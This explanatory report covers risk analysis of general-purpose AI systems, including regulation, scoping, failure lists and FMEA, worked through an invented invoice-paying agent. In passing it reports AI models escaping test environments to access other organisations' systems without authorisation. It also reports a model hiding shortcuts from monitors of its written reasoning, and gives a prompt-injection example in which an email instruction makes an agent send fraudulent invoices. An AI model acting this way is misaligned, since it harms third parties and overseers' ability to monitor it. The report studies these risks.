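# Risk analysis of complex AI systems: finding errors and attacks and estimating the damage

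## What a risk analysis states, and its steps

A risk analysis is a structured account of how a system can cause harm, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers have long written such analyses for nuclear reactors, aircraft and medical devices. More recently, laws and voluntary agreements have begun to call for them from the companies that build the most advanced AI models. These models are hard to analyze because a single model can have many uses. With some software around it, one language model may draft letters for a law firm, answer patients' questions for a clinic and pay invoices for a builder, and an analyst has to say something useful about all three. The basic terms of risk analysis are older than AI models and can be explained using a simpler machine.

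### The basic terms

A *hazard* is a property or state of a system that can lead to harm. A motorised garage door is a hazard because it is heavy and a motor drives it down. The hazard exists even when nothing happens. A *failure mode* is one specific way in which part or all of a system can go wrong. For example, the light sensor that should stop the door may fail to detect what is beneath it. A snapped spring is another failure mode of the same door. Each failure mode needs its own entry in the analysis because it has its own causes and remedy.

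*Likelihood* is how probable an event is in a stated period or number of uses. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a household closes the door 1,000 times a year, something is in the way ten of those times, and the sensor misses one obstacle in 100. The door then hits something 0.1 times a year, or about once in ten years. Per closing, the likelihood is one in 10,000. This sounds much more reassuring but describes the same risk, so a likelihood is nearly useless without its period or number of uses.

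*Severity* is how much harm an event does if it happens. Say that 99 hits in 100 dent a car or crush a bin, at a cost of 200 dollars, and that one in 100 injures a child. *Risk* is the combination of the likelihood of harm and its severity. The usual way to combine them is the expected loss, which multiplies the likelihood $p_i$ of each outcome by its cost $c_i$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_i p_i c_i$$

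For the dents, this gives 0.1 × 0.99 × 200, or about 20 dollars a year. The injury has a likelihood of 0.1 × 0.01 a year, or once in 1,000 years.

Most households would not worry about either figure. But at the same risk per door, a manufacturer with a million such doors in use should expect 1,000 injured children a year.

Expected loss also doesn't show whether a risk consists of frequent small losses or a rare large one. Regular dents that cost 20 dollars a year and a one-in-50,000 yearly chance of losing a million dollars have the same expected loss, yet almost nobody would treat them alike. A careful analysis therefore reports both likelihood and severity, not only their product.

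*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two definitions of risk used by standards bodies. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. Under the first definition, a company can list a delayed product launch as a risk alongside an injured customer. The safety definition suits AI failures better, provided that harm also includes lost money and interrupted services.

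### Three questions, five steps

A risk analysis states what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each entry needs all three. Readers can't decide which scenarios to deal with first if they don't know how likely each one is, and a failure rate alone measures how reliable a system is, not how much damage its failures would do.

This work is part of a longer process. Ziosi and colleagues adapt five steps from ISO 31000, and all five apply to the garage door example.

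| Step | What people settle in it | The garage door |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system's purpose, boundary and users, and the criteria for acceptable risk | One house, or every door of this model? Does the remote control count as part of the door? |
| Identification | Sources of risk, possible events, existing controls, consequences | The sensor misses an obstacle; the spring snaps; a thief copies the remote's signal |
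| Analysis | The likelihood and severity of each event | A hit every ten years, an injury every 1,000 |
| Evaluation | Whether the risk is acceptable under the criteria | The maker decides whether it can accept 1,000 injuries a year |
| Mitigation | How to reduce the risk until it is acceptable | A second sensor, a weaker motor |

ISO 31000 calls the last step "treatment", which includes options such as passing the risk to someone else or accepting it. Ziosi and colleagues prefer "mitigation" because those options do not reduce harm. For example, insurance pays for a car dented by a door but doesn't make the door come down less often.

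Analysis should be kept separate from evaluation. Analysis estimates how often the door hits someone, which is a question of fact even when the answer is uncertain. Whether that is too often is a matter for evaluation. It depends on what people are willing to tolerate, and the person who estimates the rate has no special authority to decide it. The following sections cover scope, identification, analysis, and how to check a finished analysis. They discuss evaluation and mitigation only where these change an estimate.

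Even the early steps of a risk analysis lack settled guidance for AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI-specific risk management standards predate general-purpose systems and assume a narrow system built for a known task. The intended use of a narrow system largely determines the scope of the analysis, but for a general-purpose system someone has to choose the scope.

### Errors, attacks, and two kinds of threat model

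Harm from an AI system can begin with mis-programming or an external attack. *Mis-programming* here means any mistake by the makers or operators in code, data, training objective, configuration or design. An *external attack* is a deliberate attempt by an outsider to make the system fail, leak information or act for the attacker. In the garage door example, an installer who sets the motor's force too high has mis-programmed the door, while a burglar who records the remote control's signal and plays it back is attacking it.

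A risk analysis separates errors from attacks because their likelihoods behave differently. The likelihood of mis-programming reflects both chance and ignorance. Chance determines which closing of the door coincides with a moment when the sensor is blind. Ignorance concerns facts that are already fixed, such as whether the installer set the force too high. A 5% probability for that mistake describes what the analyst knows, and a ten-minute inspection could settle it. In both cases, the fault doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching, so testing is fairly direct, and enough ordinary closings will show roughly how often the sensor fails.

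An attack depends on an opponent's choices. A burglar looks for the house with the weakest remote and comes when the family is away. If the owner replaces the remote, the burglar may try a window. A thousand uneventful closings are decent evidence that the sensor is reliable, but they are almost no help in predicting what a burglar who has not tried yet will do. The likelihood of an attack depends on what the attacker stands to gain, what the attempt requires and what the defender did last, so it can rise suddenly even if the system stays the same.

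A mistake and an attack often combine to cause one event. A maker that ships every remote with the same code has made a design mistake, but it may do no harm for years until a thief learns of it. To estimate the likelihood of such an event, the analyst needs to consider both the mistake and the attack.

Some events look like attacks but have no attacker. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. To the affected organisations these were intrusions, but this report classes them as mis-programming because no outsider caused them. The fault lay in the test environment's configuration, the models' training, or both.

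Specialists use "threat modelling" for the study of both attacks on an AI system and attacks carried out with one, which regularly confuses people who come to AI risk from computer security. A security engineer who builds a threat model of a company's email assistant wants to know who might subvert the assistant, and through which inputs. The harm from such an attack falls first on the assistant's operator and users. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists two established methods for modelling attacks of this kind, STRIDE and PASTA, which break an attacker's behaviour into steps that an analyst can assess. A researcher on catastrophic risk may build a threat model of the language model behind that assistant to study who might use it to write malware or develop a biological weapon. In that case the model may be working exactly as designed, and the victims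 may never have used it.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues faced this problem in the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its glossary uses "risk modelling" for the study of the pathways by which a model could cause large-scale harm, because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. One incident can still involve both an attack on an AI system and an attack with it. For example, an outsider hides an instruction in an email, and a company's AI assistant obeys it and sends fraudulent invoices to the company's clients. The sections on attacks below start with the AI system as the target and then trace the harm that follows.

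### From reactors to language models

Quantifying such chains of events became an engineering discipline in the nuclear industry. Reactor catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their yearly probability by counting them. For the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, analysts instead broke the catastrophe down into smaller events that people could observe, assigned a probability to each, and combined the probabilities through a logical structure. Jackson and colleagues call the study the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, the diagrams that represent this structure. The garage door calculation above is a simple version of the method. It multiplies the number of obstacles per year by the share that the sensor misses and by the share of hits that injure someone, so a household can estimate the injury rate without waiting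 1,000 years.

The approach, known as probabilistic risk assessment, spread through the aerospace and chemical industries, and regulators built it into their rules. Jackson and colleagues point out that it assumes analysts can identify and specify in advance the ways a system fails. This assumption holds reasonably well for a pump or a valve, but much less well for a language model in an open-ended setting, whose decision logic is opaque and whose errors may not look like errors. For example, a wrong drug dose in the model's output can read as fluently as the right one.

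That is a serious objection to copying the reactor method wholesale, but a weaker one to quantified analysis in general. Breaking a rare event into more common parts still helps when some of the parts are uncertain, as long as the analyst says which ones. Jackson and colleagues describe one such adaptation of the method. Assessors work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact, trace pathways from those to harm in society, place each risk in a band, and write down their assumptions. They do not derive a single probability from a failure record, because most of these harms have no such record.

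### Who requires a risk analysis

The most detailed requirements come from the European Union. The AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, places duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely. Providers can meet those duties by following the code of practice, which is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Providers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. The rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models or order recalls began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code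 of Practice* (2025).

Few companies fall under the safety chapter. In a statement that accompanies Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs wrote that they had drafted it assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. Its subject matter is also narrow. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. The chapter applies to models, not to the finished systems that other companies build from them, although signatories should take those systems into account where they can foresee them. A model provider's report to the EU therefore won't tell a clinic how often its own assistant will give patients bad advice.

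California's law is less demanding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk (which the statute defines by a threshold of harm) and report critical safety incidents. Large developers send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the legislative digest that CalMatters hosts. The method of assessment is largely up to the developer.

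At the federal level, companies have only made promises. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the first deadlines. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

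The auditors' task is also narrower than a risk analysis. According to Mascellino, they are to assess whether a company's controls work. An auditor can confirm that a monitor catches 95% of planted test cases even if no one has estimated how often real cases will arise or how much damage a missed one would do. None of the accord's four layers of control, as Mascellino describes them, requires these estimates.

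The European code requires signatories to model each systemic risk and to estimate the probability and severity of harm, in both cases with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines this phrase as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as what providers themselves accept as best. Signatories must therefore go beyond accepted industry practice, but the code does not name any method that would be good enough. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, write that there is currently no consensus on what counts as state of the art.

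Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that the wider community of experts should decide which methods count as the state of the art, because providers would be judging their own work if they decided alone. They propose three tests for a method: providers can feasibly adopt it, its burden is proportionate to its effect, and outsiders can check its results. The Future Society, which co-wrote the proposal, adds in a summary with the same title (2026) that the EU's AI Office should keep a public register of the methods that currently qualify.

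The vagueness about method is defensible, because a method fixed in 2025 could have been obsolete within a year or two and a legal text is slow to change. But the code is just as vague about the form of the estimate. Its examples of acceptable estimates include both a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros and a single word, such as "moderate". If two signatories studied the same risk and reported it in those two ways, a regulator could not easily tell whether they agreed.

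## Setting the boundary of a system used in many domains

Two estimates of a risk can differ because they cover different things. One analyst may study a language model on its own, while another studies the same model with access to a company's bank account. Their estimates could differ a thousandfold without either analyst making a mistake. An analyst therefore starts by setting a boundary, which specifies the components, uses, people and period that the analysis covers.

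### Model, system and deployment

From here on, this report uses an invented example with illustrative numbers. A company, the provider, has trained a language model and sells it as part of an *agent*, an AI system that produces text and also acts through software tools. The agent reads an organisation's mail, writes records and pays invoices. The provider's customers are 400 clinics, 250 firms and 1,000 software teams, and the agent makes 2 million invoice payments a year for them in total.

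The *model* is the trained neural network, which produces text from text and can't send payments on its own. The *system* is the model together with everything that enables or limits its actions: its standing instructions, the mailbox connection, the tools that write records and send payments, the payment limits, and the screen where a clerk can stop a payment. A *deployment* is one installation of the system by one organisation for one purpose, so the example has 1,650 deployments.

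Suppose the model drops a decimal point while copying a number from an email. A test of the model alone would score this as the same mistake in every domain, but the effects depend on where the model is used. In a software team's bug report, a page's load time of 2.5 seconds becomes 25, and the engineer notices the error on opening the page. At a building firm, unless a payment limit stops it, the agent pays $125,000 on an invoice for $1,250.00, and the firm spends weeks getting the money back. At a clinic, a dose of 2.5 milligrams prescribed in a hospital letter goes into the patient's record as 25.

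In a sectoral analysis, which might cover only the clinics, the analyst could ask people who know how clinics work, consult records of past medication errors and use one scale of harm. A *horizontal* risk analysis, which covers one system or one kind of system across all the sectors that use it, loses most of these advantages. The analyst has to compare the harm of an overdose with that of an overpayment. Evidence from one sector may not hold in another, since a million correctly paid invoices are little help in predicting how the model handles hospital letters. Information is also scattered. The provider can see what the model wrote but not what happened to the patient. The clinic knows that, but not whether 30 other clinics had the same error that week.

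This scattering is also the best reason to do the extra work, because nobody who looks at one deployment at a time would see a pattern in rare errors. The average deployment makes about 1,200 payments a year. If the agent got one payment in 10,000 wrong, a typical customer would see an error once in eight years and put it down to bad luck, while the customers together would suffer 200 wrong payments a year.

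### Why reactor and aircraft methods transfer poorly

The reactor method needs a system that can be divided into parts with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neural network cannot be divided this way. Training sets its billions of internal numbers jointly, and none of them has a failure rate of its own.

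Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, uses a distinction from software engineering between random hardware failures and systematic software failures. Relays, for example, wear out at random, and records of many relays give an average time between failures. A fault in a software design produces a failure whenever the right conditions recur, and only a change to the design removes it. Khlaaf concludes that methods built on the random failure of components don't suit AI systems.

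Both objections are right about the network but weaker about the system around it. The agent's payment tool, mailbox connection and approval screen are ordinary software parts that an analyst can list and test one by one. A systematic fault also has a rate once someone specifies the stream of inputs. If the model misreads every invoice that lists two currencies, and one invoice in 500 lists two, the fault affects one invoice in 500. An engineer can reuse a relay's failure rate in another machine that runs under similar conditions, but the misreading rate may not hold for another customer because it depends on the customer's mix of invoices. A clinic that buys only from local suppliers may never see the fault.

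Opacity is a harder problem, and updates make it worse. Wisakanto and colleagues describe the decision rules of modern AI systems as evolved rather than designed, and as often changing because of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and new releases. They compare the analyst's task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. This comparison overstates the problem for the office agent, whose model changes only when its provider updates it. However, the provider's customers may not hear about these updates.

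Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how quickly changes to providers' models can make a finished test out of date. In September 2025, Facchini had four models from different providers decide how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth still ran under the same date-stamped name and received identical prompts, but its preference for founders from elite universities was only about four fifths as large as before. This is weak evidence of an unannounced change to the model, because Facchini can't tell what changed and the 2025 data include no provider record of which model replied. The retirements are certain, and the notice that providers promised for such changes ranged from none to six months.

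Other evidence suggests that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who examined ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through a model name that the provider can point at updated versions. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. Smaller changes also matter when other software processes the model's output. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial in which one Claude model wrapped its output in extra data and another wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python. A payment tool that expects a bare number could reject or misread such output.

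Facchini also found that every model, old or new, favoured founders from elite universities, though the size of the bias changed between models. If this pattern holds more widely, analysts can reuse a list of failure modes for the next version but will need to measure the rates again. One bias in one task is weak evidence, but this approach is sensible anyway because checking an old list takes little work.

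Reactor and aircraft analysts also have the advantage of a fixed use. Aircraft makers class possible failures from minor to catastrophic and aim to keep catastrophic ones below one per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Ziosi and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits make sense because one flight hour or plant-year is much like the next. The office agent has no such unit. It may file a newsletter in one use and send 100,000 dollars to a supplier in the next, so the analyst needs a separate rate for each kind of task. The tasks will also change. A receptionist who finds that the agent summarises letters well may start asking it which patients can wait.

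Aviation's approach to software depends even more on a fixed purpose, because engineers write down what the software must do and check it against those requirements. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) credits the industry's software standard, DO-178, with an extraordinary record: no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under it. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 do not break that record, because the flight-control software met its specification and the specification was wrong. The method therefore depends on having the right requirements, and nobody can write a complete list of them for a general-purpose model. Khlaaf notes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

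Finally, the same model can do well or badly depending on who uses it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. When given the scenarios directly, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than a control group that mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge. This was partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only some of the necessary information.

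The models in that study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and the gap may be smaller with current ones. But neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how real people would fare, so an analyst who tests any model without its users could be misled in the same way. Results also differ between groups of users. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial of 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had a model's advice and 2.0% of those whose officers did not, a difference that was not significant. The trials measured different outcomes,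 so the differences in results can't be explained by the users alone. Still, no single figure for a model's medical accuracy would have predicted all of these results.

This is a difference of degree, since safety engineers have always had to account for the people who run a machine. But a reactor control room has a small, trained crew that follows written procedures, while the office agent works in 1,650 places with receptionists, bookkeepers and engineers, most of whom haven't been trained to use it.

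### Stating an operating envelope

To deal with open-ended uses, Khlaaf proposes assessing the risks of a general-purpose AI system separately for each intended use. This follows the practice for automated cars, whose designers write an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which the car is designed to work properly. A maker that limits its car to highways in clear weather doesn't have to show that it works on city streets in snow. Aviation authorities likewise certify each aircraft design against specific requirements. For an AI system, the description would cover the field of application, the people involved, the points where harm can enter or leave the system, the protected groups it could affect (such as those defined by age or disability) and the assets at stake.

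*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) adapts the idea to business agents. Its "operational envelope" includes the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the properties that must hold in every run, and the regulations that limit its decisions. For the office agent, the envelope might permit paying invoices below a set amount and require that the agent never pay the same invoice twice. An envelope can rule out things that a system is able to do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can find its way through a crowded hospital corridor but must stay out at certain hours because of hospital policy.

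This answers much of the objection about uses. An analyst can estimate how often the agent pays the wrong amount without assessing how well the same model writes poetry. Several regulatory frameworks now rely on operational design domains, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes that they remain difficult to define.

With a language model, the first difficulty is noticing that the system has left its operating domain. A car can detect rain with a sensor, but an email about a patient's chest pain arrives in the same mailbox as an invoice, and often only the model's own reading of the text, which is itself being tested, separates them. According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, once a system operates outside its domain, every guarantee that depends on the domain lapses. The analyst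 therefore has to estimate how often the agent leaves its domain as well as how often it fails within it.

An envelope also does not bind the people outside it. An attacker can send an ordinary-looking invoice, and a receptionist can ask for medical advice that the provider's terms forbid. Merely declaring such uses out of bounds does not make the clinic safer. Ziosi and colleagues argue that an analysis must cover unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and they find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

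In a horizontal analysis, separate assessments for each use can also miss risks that the uses share. Khlaaf's approach would produce one assessment for clinics, one for firms and one for software teams. Each could be sound while all of them missed that a single bad update would reach every customer on the same day. The section on adding up damage covers such shared dependencies. To set the boundary, it is enough to write an envelope for each sector and keep the common model and tools in a part of the analysis that covers every sector.

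### Harm from systems that work

A system can stay inside its envelope, work as designed and still do harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how harm from AI occurs in practice. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 cases of harm or near misses. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from an earlier review of over 200 incidents, then checked them against a random sample of 200.

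| Mechanism | How the harm arises | What it might look like with the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Someone builds a system in order to do harm | None, if the provider is honest |
| Misuse | A user turns a system to harmful ends against its developer's wishes | A bookkeeper has the agent draft false invoices |
| Attack | An outsider subverts the system | A hidden instruction in an email redirects a payment |
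| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions or gives biased output | The model drops a decimal point |
| Failure of human oversight | The person who should catch an error lets it through | A clerk approves 300 payments without reading them |
| Integration harm | The system works but doesn't suit its setting | Fast, correct payments leave a small firm short of cash for wages |

AI failures played a part in 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, more than any other mechanism. An analyst who draws the system boundary tightly around the model will miss several of the others. Chicago's police introduced ShotSpotter, a system that detects the sound of gunfire, in 2016. According to an evaluation that Hoffmann cites, it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then responded more slowly to emergency calls and were less likely to make an arrest. An analysis of the detector alone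 would have counted missed gunshots and false alarms, but not the harm to the officers' other work.

Human oversight can be much weaker in practice than it looks on a diagram. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to catch people who sat English tests for others, and two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, yet the reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the British government cancelled visas based on their findings. If the office agent's scope includes a clerk who approves payments, the analyst has to examine what that clerk does when busy.

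Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly" with a model's capabilities, and that the context, manner and governance of its design, testing and use are stronger determinants. The evidence is a collection of cases in which simple, single-purpose systems did serious damage. In one, an algorithm that allocated home care to disabled people in Arkansas miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of recipients. Such cases prove that a weak system in a sensitive setting can hurt many people, but they don't measure a correlation, because the study doesn't score the systems for capability or count how many of each kind were in use without incident. The database also relies on journalism, which favours striking stories, as Hoffmann acknowledges.

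The conclusion is therefore a reason to put context inside the boundary, but not a reason to leave capability out. Capability also changes the context, because firms give better models more permissions. Few firms would have let a 2022 chatbot pay their invoices. A better model may make fewer mistakes per payment than that chatbot would have, but still do more damage because it is allowed to make payments.

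### A scope statement for the office agent

A scope statement sets all this down before anyone starts listing failures. The one below is for the invented agent.

| Item | What the analysis covers |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Reading incoming mail, writing records, paying invoices |
| Model | One named version with its settings and safety filters |
| System | Standing instructions, mailbox connection, record and payment tools, payment limits, approval screen, logs |
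| Deployments | 400 clinics, 250 firms and 1,000 software teams, with a separate envelope for each group |
| Volume and period | 2 million invoice payments over one year |
| People | Staff who use the agent or approve its actions; patients, suppliers and clients who may never have heard of it |
| Uses beyond the purpose | Those that the provider can foresee, such as a receptionist asking for medical advice |
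| Harm | Injury, lost money, leaked information, interrupted services |
| Outside services | Banks, mail hosts and data centres, as causes of failure in the agent; not their own internal workings |
| Excluded | Use of the bare model by others, for example to write malware; slow effects on jobs and skills |
| Triggers for review | A new model version, a new tool, a higher payment limit, a new sector |

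Many of the people in the table are not customers. Ziosi and colleagues give a similar example from a standard on well-being, which lists pedestrians, taxi unions and parking enforcers among those affected by self-driving cars. If the agent misfiles an invoice and a supplier goes unpaid, the supplier has suffered a loss, even though no complaint from the supplier will appear in the provider's logs.

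The row for outside services is the hardest to fill in. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list what an AI system depends on or who is responsible where one company's product connects to another's. The provider of the office agent might know its own data centre well but not know which mail host a clinic uses. A practical rule is to include an outside service whenever its failure could make the agent do something harmful, and to record it as unknown if nobody can name it.

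The triggers for review are events rather than dates, as Facchini recommends for audits. A yearly review could come months too late if the provider replaced the model, and would be needless if nothing had changed. Event-based review works only if someone tells the analyst about changes, so a clinic that does its own analysis should ask the provider for a version number with every response.

Exclusions keep the analysis manageable, but they limit how the result can be used. Jackson and colleagues report a view from their expert workshop that many current risk models may in effect give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Such a figure can still help the provider decide whether a payment limit is worth more than a second approval. It can't show that the agent is safe enough for clinics, since the scenarios left out could be the ones that matter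 most there. But each added scenario needs evidence, and the workshop's participants doubted that very detailed models were worth building when the data behind them are so poor. For the office agent, this is a reason to cover all three groups of customers roughly before studying any one closely.

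## Listing failures caused by mis-programming

Once analysts have set the scope, they list the ways the system can fail within it. Any failure they leave out counts as zero in the estimated total. To find failures caused by mis-programming, analysts can start by identifying where people make decisions about the system, since any of those decisions can be wrong.

### Where mistakes enter

With the office agent, people make such decisions in at least six places. A programmer can write faulty *code*, such as a routine that reads 03/04 as March 4 when the supplier meant April 3. The *training data* may contain so few European invoices that the model reads 1.250,00 as 1.25. The *training objective* may reward the wrong thing, such as the number of invoices cleared, and the model could then learn to clear doubtful ones. An administrator may make an error in the *configuration*, such as entering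 a payment limit in the wrong currency. A *tool interface* can mismatch two parts that each work correctly, for instance if the model states amounts in dollars and the payment tool expects cents. *Human procedures* can be faulty too, for instance if nobody is responsible for updating suppliers' bank details.

A programming mistake often causes a failure in a different part of the system. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) sorts fifteen failure modes by whether they arise inside the model, in its input, or in the surrounding software and procedures. In one, a conversation grows longer than the model can take in at once, and the software cuts the oldest part, which may contain the customer's instructions, without an error message. If a firm's instruction never to pay a certain supplier before the 15th were cut and the agent paid early, the firm would probably blame the model rather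 than the software. In another, an operator sends some requests to a weaker model to save money, and accuracy falls without triggering an alarm.

Several small mistakes can also combine over many years. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in ordinary, non-AI software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the causes to 2003. That year, Knight stopped using a function named Power Peg but left the code on the servers of its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router, which left Power Peg unable to stop by itself, and did not retest the function.

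In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router. The code reused a flag, an on/off marker attached to orders, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and no written procedure required a second person to check. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders to the exchanges. Within about 45 minutes, these orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

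Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight had also reviewed its controls the year before. According to the SEC, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An inventory of controls is a poor substitute for a list of failures because it omits failures that have no control. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule, according to an SEC press release (2013).

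A mistake in a training objective can be harder to notice because nothing crashes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a task, before it answers. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so anyone who counted only the open ones would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise models' written reasoning. People and monitoring software read that text to catch misbehaviour, and penalising it can reward a model for leaving things out.

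The Google mistake therefore also weakened a way of detecting bad behaviour. A useful check for each listed mistake is whether it would disable or weaken a control that other entries rely on.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard engineering method for making such a list. It grew out of US military procedures of the late 1940s, and it works forward from the parts of a system to the harm they could cause. (Fault trees, which the next section but one covers, work backward from the harm.) An FMEA team usually proceeds as follows:

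1. Divide the system into parts or process steps, and write down what each one should do.
2. For each part, list the ways in which it could fail to do this: not at all, only partly, wrongly or at the wrong time.
3. Record the causes of each failure mode and its effects, first on neighbouring parts and then on people.
4. Record the controls that already exist.
5. Rate severity, occurrence and detection, each from 1 to 10.
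6. Multiply the three ratings to get the *risk priority number* (RPN), work on the highest numbers first, and rate those failure modes again afterwards.

The occurrence rating measures likelihood. A higher detection rating means the failure is harder to detect, and a 10 means that existing controls will almost certainly miss it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses the name failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) for versions that rank the failure modes. Many engineers use FMEA for versions with or without ranking.

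The table below applies the method to four failures of the office agent. All the numbers are invented. A severity rating of 3 means a loss of $1,000 each time a failure gets past the controls, 5 means $10,000, 7 means $100,000 and 9 means $1 million. An occurrence rating of 2 means one failure a year across all customers, 6 means 100 and 8 means 1,000. A detection rating of 6 means the controls miss one failure in 100, 8 means they miss one in ten, and 10 means they miss all of them.

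| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing control | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model drops a decimal point | Few similar invoices in the training data | A firm overpays a supplier a hundredfold | Payment limit, clerk's approval | 7 | 6 | 6 | 252 |
| The payment tool pays an invoice twice | The tool repeats a request after a timeout | A supplier receives double | Check for repeated invoice numbers | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 |
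| The agent pays a supplier's old account | Nobody updates the supplier records | The money goes astray | The bank's check of the account name | 5 | 6 | 6 | 180 |
| The agent converts foreign invoices at an old exchange rate | An update installs the wrong rate file | Many firms overpay until someone notices | None | 9 | 2 | 10 | 180 |

The team would start with the decimal point failure. It might add software that compares each invoice with the firm's original purchase order. If the controls then missed only one error in 10,000, the detection rating would fall from 6 to 2 and the RPN from 252 to 84.

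Much of the value of this work comes from the questions people have to ask before they multiply the numbers. To fill in the last row, someone has to ask what would stop a bad exchange rate, and would find that nothing does. Knight could have found its problem the same way, by treating the installation of new code as a process step and asking what would happen if a server were left out.

### Why multiplied ratings can misorder risks

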